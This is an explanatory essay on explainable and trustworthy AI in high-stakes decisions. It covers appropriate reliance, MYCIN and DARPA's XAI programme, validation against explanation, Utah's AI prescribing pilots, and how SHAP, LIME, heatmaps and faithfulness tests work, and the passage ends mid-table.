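# Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Human Decisions in High-Stakes Settings

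## AI advice in high-stakes decisions

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. Much of it deals with decision support, in which an AI system gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to read scans, lenders to score loan applicants, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and officials to pick out cases for investigation. The systems make mistakes, and users often cannot see how they produce their outputs. Researchers and regulators commonly propose explanations as the remedy, on the view that people who can see the reasons behind advice should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

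### A doctor, an X-ray and a rating

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants faced roughly the following situation. A patient has acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the treatments differ. The clinician has the patient's history, some laboratory results, a chest X-ray and an AI model's rating of how likely pneumonia is. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap over the X-ray, marking the areas that counted most towards the rating.

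Most decision support follows the same sequence, as when a doctor uses AI to help read an X-ray. The model takes in the image and computes a rating. Software may add an explanation, such as a heatmap. The doctor weighs this information against their own reading of the patient and decides on a diagnosis. The correct diagnosis may or may not become known later.

Practice varies, above all in when the person sees the advice. The Michigan clinicians got the rating along with the X-ray. In hospitals that took part in an early rollout of chest AI in England's National Health Service (NHS), human readers finished their own assessment before they looked at the AI output, according to *Early NHS rollout of chest AI reveals complex slow progress*. That software is mostly used to look for lung cancer, and its use is growing fast. In *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, from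 June 2026, the UK government reports that AI has helped over 4 million patients get a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear, and promises the technology to every NHS trust in England by 2029. But NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the NHS, lets centres that already use AI on chest X-rays from primary care continue only under an evaluation framework and alongside clinician review.

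The last step, learning the outcome, is most often missing. A doctor who treats for pneumonia and sees the patient recover cannot always be sure the patient had pneumonia. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Even a known outcome is partly luck. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) gives the example of two loan applicants with the same profile and the same AI recommendation, only one of whom defaults. So people who work with AI advice for years may get little chance to learn from experience when it is wrong. This is part of the appeal of explanations, which people receive before they decide.

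These decisions are high-stakes because a mistake can do serious and sometimes irreversible harm. The people affected also have a claim to reasons. A patient may ask why the doctor prefers one treatment to another, and a defendant who stays in jail may ask why the judge thought release too risky. A high score from a computer is a poor answer to either question. Someone must also be accountable for the result. Zhang uses the term "AI-assisted decision-making" to stress that humans make the decisions and bear the responsibility. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the developers of the 1970s medical program MYCIN, argues that doctors need to understand why a recommendation is appropriate before they act on it, because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do.

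### Black boxes and explanations

The doctor in the example cannot follow how the model got from the X-ray to the rating. A model is called a black box when its workings are too complex or too secret for its users to follow. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes a black box as a system whose users can see the inputs and outputs but none of the inner workings. A neural network that reads X-rays is hard to follow because it computes the rating through a very long series of calculations on pixel values, and few of the intermediate numbers correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. A commercial risk score may use simple arithmetic that the company keeps as a trade secret.

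One way around the problem is to use an interpretable model instead of a black box. Its designers restrict its form so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. A small decision tree for pneumonia, for example, might check for fever, then a raised white-cell count, then a shadow on the lung, and give a probability at the end of each branch. The doctor could trace the branch for a given patient and see whether it used the patient's age.

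The alternative is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap, that a separate step produces after training to explain the model's output. A decision tree's branches are the computation itself, but a heatmap is separate from the model's computation and may not match it accurately. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls opening the black box "key to building human trust" but says on the same page that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

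An informative heatmap can also be hard to interpret. For part of the Michigan experiment, the researchers deliberately built a flawed model. They trained it to predict the patient's age and presented its output to clinicians as a pneumonia rating, so patients aged 80 or over scored high whatever the state of their lungs. The model's heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs, where low bone density indicated the patient's age. A doctor who interpreted the heatmap correctly had good reason to reject the rating, but no caption explained this. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

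### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a doctor's attitude towards the model, while trustworthiness consists of the model's properties that justify relying on it for a given task. A doctor might well trust the age-driven model because its rating looks precise and its heatmap looks professional, even though the model is not trustworthy as a guide to pneumonia.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as the observable behaviour of accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice. People can have to rely on a system they distrust. They can also trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them.

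Overreliance, which researchers also call automation bias, is following AI advice that is wrong. For example, a doctor might accept a pneumonia rating driven by the patient's age and diagnose pneumonia in an 84-year-old who actually has heart failure. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, as when a doctor dismisses a sound model's high rating and misses a case of pneumonia. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

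Zhang concentrates on overreliance, on the grounds that underreliance only forgoes an improvement, while overreliance means that the AI has changed a decision for the worse. This is a reasonable way for researchers to decide which risks of a new tool to worry about. But underreliance can also harm patients, as in the case of the missed pneumonia, where the correct rating was on the screen.

Accepting every recommendation is not appropriate reliance, even when it yields good results. Raees and Papangelis note that users of a highly accurate system can perform well this way without telling good advice from bad. They will then follow the system's errors too. Increasing trust is therefore the wrong goal for an explanation. If a heatmap made doctors more willing to accept every rating, it would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, and whether patients benefited would depend on how often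 the model was right. A helpful explanation has to make people more likely to accept correct advice and more likely to reject wrong advice.

### Explanations in early expert systems

People wanted AI systems to explain their advice long before today's black-box models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists) to advise physicians on treating infections. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a command that displayed the rule currently in use, to help find bugs. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. They took the idea further after reading a 1973 essay by G. Anthony Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT. Gorry argued that experts could correct a program only if it laid out each step and fact in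 its reasoning in terms a physician could understand.

By 1975, physicians could use two commands, WHY and HOW, to get explanations from MYCIN. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how they worked in a sample consultation. When prompted to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply: the bacterium is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), so if the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. Typing WHY again shows that the family matters for identifying the organism. HOW shows where a finding came from. For the oxygen finding, MYCIN displays the rule that produced it, and for the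 gram stain it displays "You said so" with the number of the question the physician had answered.

MYCIN was an interpretable model in the sense given above. Its explanations were the same rules that produced its advice, so they could hardly differ from the reasoning behind it.

Doctors appeared to want computer advice to come with explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate 15 possible features of a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked next to last, at −0.45. But 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, the other 61 had ties to Stanford, and nearly half of the whole group had no experience with computers. The survey measured what doctors in 1980 thought they would want, not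 whether explanations would improve their decisions.

Early explanations listed a program's steps without justifying them. William Swartout found this problem at MIT while working on a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75 and could report that it had done so. It could not explain that high calcium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can also cause, because the programmer had used that fact to write the code but had not included it in the program. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout compares this to following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded how each step followed from them. MYCIN's developers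 found the same gap in their own rules, and also found that a simple question from a user could mean four or five different things.

This early work gave explanation two purposes that do not fit together easily. Swartout wanted users to discover when a system "is being pushed beyond the bounds of its expertise", which is a safeguard against overreliance. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, lists persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate among the functions of a good explanation. An explanation that can persuade users to accept unexpected advice when it is right can also do damage by persuading them to accept it when it is wrong.

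### DARPA's programme and the chain it assumed

Expert systems proved too brittle for real-world use, and the machine-learning models that overtook them had no readable rules. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on this problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which outlined the programme for prospective bidders, treated the psychology of explanation as a separate area alongside explainable models and the interfaces that would present them. Work began in May 2017, with 11 teams building systems and a twelfth studying how people explain things and understand explanations.

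*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, reports that the programme aimed for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its intended user was someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to examine more closely. Appropriate trust includes knowing when to doubt the system. DARPA backed several methods, partly because it believed the most accurate models were the hardest to explain. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features people could recognise, some built interpretable models, and some probed a finished black box from outside to infer an approximate account of how it worked.

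The programme was based on a causal chain in which a good explanation improves the user's understanding of the system, better understanding leads to appropriate reliance, and appropriate reliance leads to better decisions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which sets out how to measure each stage, presents this chain as a hypothesis. In its version, satisfying explanations give users a good mental model (their working knowledge of the system), which in turn enables appropriate trust and good performance. The researchers had not settled the order of the links. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the same programme, explanations improve mental models and performance, and these together produce appropriate trust. The planned experiments could have shown that explanations did not help, since they compared people who worked with explanations, with partial ones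 and with none.

Whether explanations lead to understanding, and understanding to better decisions, is an empirical question. For this to happen in the pneumonia case, the doctor must first notice that the heatmap highlights bone and infer that the model's rating reflects age. The doctor must then set the rating aside, even if it matches their first impression. Finally, the patient benefits only if the doctor's own diagnosis is better than the one they rejected. A heatmap could also make the rating look more scientific without helping the doctor understand it.

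DARPA's own user studies gave the chain qualified support. They had about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 took part unsupervised, many of them online. Turek, then the programme's manager, reports in the July 2021 summary *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that gave explanations, and that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, as the chain requires. The preference alone is weak evidence, since people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. Turek adds that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. A doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe may have little attention to spare for interpreting a heatmap.

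## What makes decision support worthy of trust

A doctor who acts on a wrong pneumonia rating risks giving a patient with heart failure antibiotics and nothing for the heart. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) includes this kind of risk in its definition of trust: a person trusts a model when they believe it can do a particular job and accept that they will bear the consequences if it fails. In the paper's example, a loan officer who uses a credit score trusts it only if a default would matter and the officer knows the score could be wrong.

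An officer who has already decided on the applicant does not depend on the score, so trust is not involved. Many experiments fail this condition because they ask people whether they trust a model on a task they could easily do alone. Jacovi and colleagues classified seven datasets for studying explanations of language-processing models. Only two or three had a task laborious enough, and mistakes serious enough, for a question about trust to mean much.

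### Warranted trust

People trust a model to do something specific, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. The age-driven model in the Michigan experiment might be reliable for estimating age, though it is a poor guide to pneumonia. Users also need to know when a model is right, which its average accuracy does not show. Suppose a model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If the two groups are the same size, the model is right half the time overall, no better than a coin toss. But a lender who knew its accuracy for each group could use the predictions for salaried applicants and ignore or even reverse the others.

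The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to treating more trust as a goal in itself. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she argues that trust is valuable when people place it in trustworthy agents and activities and harmful when they misplace it, so they need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. Jacovi and colleagues define a similar idea in causal terms, where trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted if something else does.

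They use a polished interface to illustrate unwarranted trust. Good models often come with polished interfaces because well-funded projects tend to have both. But a doctor who trusts a model because of its interface would trust it just as much if a software update ruined its predictions. The doctor's trust is unwarranted even while the model is excellent, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the advice.

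The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a model, secretly make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. The amount by which trust changes shows how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust. Explanations can also produce unwarranted trust, since a plausible reason for a mistake does not fix the model. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on medical AI, mentions a study in which people trusted an AI more after it made a mistake, provided they got a plausible reason for the failure.

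Some philosophers think the word "trust" is out of place here. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust on any familiar philosophical account, and that patients who have to rely on them may come to trust their doctors less. Jacovi and colleagues partly accommodate this view by limiting their definition to users who attribute intentions to the AI, and they allow that "reliance" may be the better word for other users. The choice of word matters for the relationship between doctor and patient, but it makes little difference to a doctor deciding whether to act on a rating, who needs grounds either way.

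Grounds for warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning or its track record. A patient might believe a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Reasoning supports warranted trust only if the user understands how the model really works and can recognise this as a good way to do the task. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for pneumonia and still not know whether it was medically sound. Users can rely on a track record only if the past cases resemble future ones.

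### From official lists to tests

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, under which trustworthy systems are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the rest.

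Few people would object to anything on these lists, but a hospital cannot check whether a model is "robust" until someone decides what it should withstand and how much error is tolerable. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, offers some of this detail for medicine. It calls for tests at outside institutions on representative, consecutively enrolled patients, with separate results for subgroups, and for continued monitoring once the tool is in use. It also warns that high accuracy on old records does not establish that a tool is useful for diagnosis.

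An invented example shows why the overall figure is not enough. A model gives each of 1,000 patients either a 90% or a 10% chance of pneumonia. Old tuberculosis has left 100 of them with lung scars, which can look like pneumonia on an X-ray, and the model's training data included few such patients.

| Patients | Rated 90% | Of these, had pneumonia | Rated 10% | Of these, had pneumonia | Model on the right side of 50% |
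|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scars (900) | 450 | 405 (90%) | 450 | 45 (10%) | 810 (90%) |
| With scars (100) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 5 (10%) | 70 (70%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 430 (86%) | 500 | 50 (10%) | 880 (88%) |

In the bottom row, the model is right for 88% of patients, and its ratings seem well calibrated, meaning that they match how often patients turn out to have the disease. Of the patients rated 90%, 86% had pneumonia. But among patients with scars, only 50% of those rated 90% had it. A doctor who treats all 50 of these patients for pneumonia will be wrong about 25, and nothing on the screen distinguishes patients with scars from others with the same rating.

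Once the hospital finds the problem, it can have the software display 50% for these patients. The model would be no better at telling scars from pneumonia, but the doctor would know to order another test. Calibration alone is not enough either. In this example, 480 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, so a model that rated everyone at 48% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would not help the doctor with any patient.

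Accuracy also depends on where the model is used. At a second hospital, where half the patients have scars, the same model would be right for about 80% of patients. The hospital therefore needs to test the model on its own patients before adopting it, and to repeat the test periodically, because a new scanner or a change in which patients doctors refer can also affect accuracy.

The hospital can also test whether the system signals its uncertainty, for example by showing a range instead of a single number, or by giving no rating for a patient unlike those in its training data. *Not someone, but something* holds that clinicians often base their level of trust on visible signs such as error ranges rather than on deep understanding. Those signs warrant trust only if they are accurate, which the hospital can check by counting how often the model is wrong when it appears certain.

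The remaining properties belong to the organisation around the model. Doctors who notice that the ratings are too high for patients with scars need to be able to tell someone with the authority to change or withdraw the model. A named party also has to answer for errors. In the 22 interviews reported in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, trust depended on clear accountability, perceived accuracy and local validation, and participants were reluctant to rely on AI without clear legal responsibility.

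In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that doctors can be unsure what to do when a model fails, even if their hospital has satisfied every statistical test.

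### Whether explanation belongs on the list

Both official lists include explanation. The EU group placed it under transparency but accepted that people cannot always explain why a black box produced a particular output. For those cases, it suggested substitutes such as keeping records that allow an audit and communicating openly about what the system can do.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, checking results can matter more than being able to explain them. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they could see that the drugs worked.

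An example from medicine strongly supports this view. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors used to give patients drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The explanation was convincing and the drugs did suppress the beats, but in 1989 a randomised trial reported that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a heatmap leaves doctors to guess what the model detected in the areas it highlights. Doctors may well guess that it detected whatever they would have looked for themselves. The researchers think explanations can help developers search for faults across many cases, but they recommend thorough validation instead for decisions about individual patients.

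The usual reply is that validation measures a model's average performance, whereas a clinician has to decide about one patient. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe an AI system is trustworthy, and that opacity undermines this. Subgroup testing would reveal the bad ratings for patients with scars only if someone thought to test that subgroup. Every patient belongs to too many groups, by age, medication, previous illness and so on, for a hospital to test them all. If an explanation attributed a patient's rating to an old scar, the doctor could discount the rating even if no one had ever tested the model on patients with scars.

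The explanation would have to faithfully identify the scar as a scar, rather than only highlight the scarred area in a heatmap.

Validation can also be more specific. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants in which stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did. A doctor who saw that the model was right for only half of the similar patients it rated at 90% confidence would be warned, even without an explanation of its reasoning. This partly answers the objection about averages, but someone still has to decide which past cases count as similar.

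The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, while a model's inputs change with the scanner and with how staff record information. Doctors can often watch a patient respond to a drug and stop it if it fails, but they may never learn whether a diagnostic rating was right. Both differences mean that a trial at one hospital justifies less confidence in a model than a comparable trial would in a drug, though neither proves that explanations work.

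Validation is least useful to people who want to contest a decision. A defendant might get a high risk score because a clerk entered another man's conviction in his file. Even if the scores are accurate across thousands of defendants, he would have no way to find the mistake. He needs to know which facts went into his score and whether the conviction changed it, and he needs someone with the power to correct the record. A full account of how the model works might not help him at all.

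Validation is therefore a better reason than explanation to rely on a system in general. An explanation of a single rating could not have shown how often the model was wrong about patients with scars. Explanations are useful for cases that validation has missed and for people who have to challenge an output, provided the explanations are faithful and people can act on them.

### What clinicians' trust responds to

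People can trust a system for reasons that do not justify trust. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate 16 short descriptions of clinical AI systems. The descriptions varied three signals about outcomes (accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five about process (interface familiarity, explainability, agreement within the team, supervision and personalisation). Ríos-Díaz then estimated how much each signal affected the ratings. Interface familiarity had the largest effect (0.71), followed by team agreement (0.64) and explainability (0.63), while stated accuracy had an effect of 0.10.

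The result for interface familiarity closely resembles the polished-screen example, since a familiar interface is no evidence of good predictions. Team agreement may be better evidence if colleagues have tested the system rather than just got used to it. It is harder to judge whether explainability warranted participants' higher trust, because they were responding to a description of an explainable system, not using an explanation to catch a mistake.

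Ríos-Díaz also calculates that the five process signals made up 80.3% of the total size of the effects. However, there were only three outcome signals, so the process signals would have made up 62.5% even if all eight had been equally strong. The size of an effect also depends on how sharply the descriptions varied that signal, and participants faced no consequences if their ratings on paper were wrong. The gap between 0.63 and 0.10 is still large enough to take seriously.

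In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and gave a questionnaire to 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trust a system, but they still wanted explanations. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify.

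These findings may be compatible, because people can sincerely put validation first when they compare reasons in the abstract, yet respond more to a familiar screen when they judge a particular system. Alternatively, the samples may differ. Members of the public seem to care more about accuracy. It outweighed every other attribute in a study of US adults, according to *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026), although the presence of a clinician also made people more willing to choose an AI-assisted visit.

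Misplaced trust affects what clinicians do. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians' trust consistently predicted whether they accepted AI recommendations, but they often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

### Trust tied to a record in Utah

Utah is trying to make an AI system's autonomy depend on its track record. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond 500 patients, physicians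 check only a weekly sample.

Only the first stage is decision support. From the 101st patient on, the AI makes the decisions, and the doctor can find errors only after they have happened.

The arrangement also covers accountability. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system during the twelve-month pilot. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also may not advertise the state's permission as an endorsement, which could create unwarranted trust.

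If physicians find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for low-risk treatments such as acne creams, but the evidence about any particular group of patients is much weaker. If one patient in ten belongs to a group that the AI handles badly, a sample of 100 includes about ten of them. Even if none of those ten has a serious error, the rate for the group could be as high as 26%.

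The record is also reliable only if physicians review the AI's suggestions carefully. If they approve them too readily, a poor system will have a clean record, and overreliance in the first stage could justify less supervision in the next. Following up patients, rather than only counting approvals, would provide a check on this.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, shows how slowly such evidence builds up. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. Spread evenly, those 1,250 patients would be six or seven per drug.

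The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page describes the pilot's status after about three months. A practitioner was still authorising every prescription. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the system benefited patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, once safety was better established.

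## How explanations are produced and how they can misstate the model

An explanation can expose a bad rating only if it is faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the model computed. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation seems to its reader. A heatmap centred on a shadow in the lung will seem reasonable to a doctor even if the shadow had no effect on the rating, while a faithful explanation may seem absurd if the model relies on bone density. Users who cannot follow the model's calculations can judge only plausibility. Whether they should believe an explanation depends on how the software produced it.

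### Dividing the credit among inputs

When a model uses tabular data, such as age, blood results or income, the usual explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these shares using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a complication from two findings, A and B. The predicted risk is 10% with neither finding, 20% with A alone, 15% with B alone and 40% with both. For a patient with both, the explanation divides the 30 percentage points above the starting 10% between A and B. Each finding's contribution depends on the order in which they are added. A adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 25 if it comes second (from 15% to 40%). B adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. The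 Shapley value is a finding's average contribution over all orders, which is 17.5 points for A and 12.5 for B. The user sees a chart that starts at 10%, adds a bar for each finding and ends at 40%.

For any number of inputs n, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is how much the prediction changes when i is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, each share is one half.

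In the example, the two findings together add 15 points more than their separate effects of 10 and 5. The Shapley rule splits this interaction evenly, giving 7.5 points to each finding, and the chart no longer shows that it exists. A second model without any interaction could produce the same chart:

| | Model with interaction | Model without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 10% | 10% |
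| A alone | 20% | 27.5% |
| B alone | 15% | 22.5% |
| Both findings | 40% | 40% |
| Credit to A, for a patient with both | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Credit to B, for a patient with both | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |

If finding A turned out to be a laboratory error, a doctor reading the chart might expect the risk to fall by 17.5 points, to 22.5%. That is correct for the model without interaction, but the other model would predict 15%.

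With 20 inputs there are over a million sets to consider, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in use, notes that a version of the method for tree-based models can compute them exactly and quickly. Most models also need a value for every input, so the software has to choose a substitute value for any input it leaves out.

LIME, another common method, approximates the model with a simpler one. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the results. Copies closer to the original usually count for more in the fit. The user sees the linear model's weights, often as bars for and against the prediction.

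With findings A and B, there are only four possible copies. If LIME weights them equally, it gives A 17.5 points and B 12.5, the same as the Shapley values. If it ignores the copy with neither finding, which is the least like the patient, it gives A 25 points and B 20. These are the amounts by which the predicted risk would fall if the patient lacked only that finding, which may be what the doctor wants to know. But they add up to 45 points when there are only 30 to explain, and LIME's fitted model would predict a risk of −5% for a patient with neither finding.

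LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs on the same case can also give noticeably different explanations. *TRACE* describes this problem as built into the method. *XAI-Units* (2025) tested explanation methods on models whose behaviour the researchers already knew. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a linear model, tended to do worse when the model being explained was far from linear.

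### Heatmaps and what they leave out

A neural network turns an X-ray into a stack of internal maps, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in each map would change the score for a chosen diagnosis. It weights the maps accordingly, adds them up and stretches the result over the X-ray as a heatmap.

Many newer image models cut the image into patches and use "attention" weights to control how much information passes between patches. Some heatmaps display these weights. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) caution in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that raw attention weights show only part of how information moves through the model.

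Ghassemi and colleagues' objection that doctors have to guess what the model detected applies even to a faithful heatmap. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map might think it explained the correct answer.

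Comparing heatmaps with a radiologist's markings doesn't show whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a test by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. The methods may have misrepresented the model, or the model may have relied on something other than the disease, in which case a faithful heatmap would also miss the disease.

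### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. The software searches for a small change to the case that leads to a different decision. A rejected loan applicant might read that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the altered application.

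A true counterfactual can still mislead by leaving out other factors that matter. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. A patient with findings A and B is flagged, but the predicted risk would be 15% without A and 20% without B, so removing either finding would remove the flag. A doctor who reads only that removing A would change the result may conclude that B does not matter.

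Counterfactuals also depend on the particular model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a change that would reverse one model's decision may not reverse the decision of an equally good model. A loan applicant could raise their income by the amount given in the counterfactual, reapply after the lender has retrained its model, and be rejected again.

Software can also show the user similar past cases and their outcomes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes case-based reasoning among the interpretable types of model and describes neural networks that use it to classify images. In these models, the comparison with earlier cases helps produce the output. A developer can also attach a search for similar cases to a black box that makes no such comparison. The cases may still help the doctor, as they helped participants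 in Wang's experiment, but they are evidence about similar patients and don't show how the model reached its rating.

### Tests of faithfulness

*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a simple check for heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. Researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and regenerate the heatmap at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so a heatmap that reflects learning should change a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from some methods barely changed. Such maps may mostly trace edges and textures in the image, which don't depend on what the model has learned.

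Later work showed that the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. Binder and colleagues warned in 2023 that some scores stay high after randomisation because part of the map's structure comes from the image itself. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the test on models for medical images. For one type of heatmap, the similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation was 0.963, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. The overall score stayed high because the maps were smooth, even though the areas a doctor would notice had changed almost completely.

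Passing this test shows that a heatmap depends on what the model learned. It does not show that the highlighted areas are the right ones. For that, researchers can remove parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. Poolpol and colleagues did this with seven methods and a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared several ways of removing patches. In the table, which shows three of the methods, a lower score means that confidence fell faster:

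| How the patches were ranked | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

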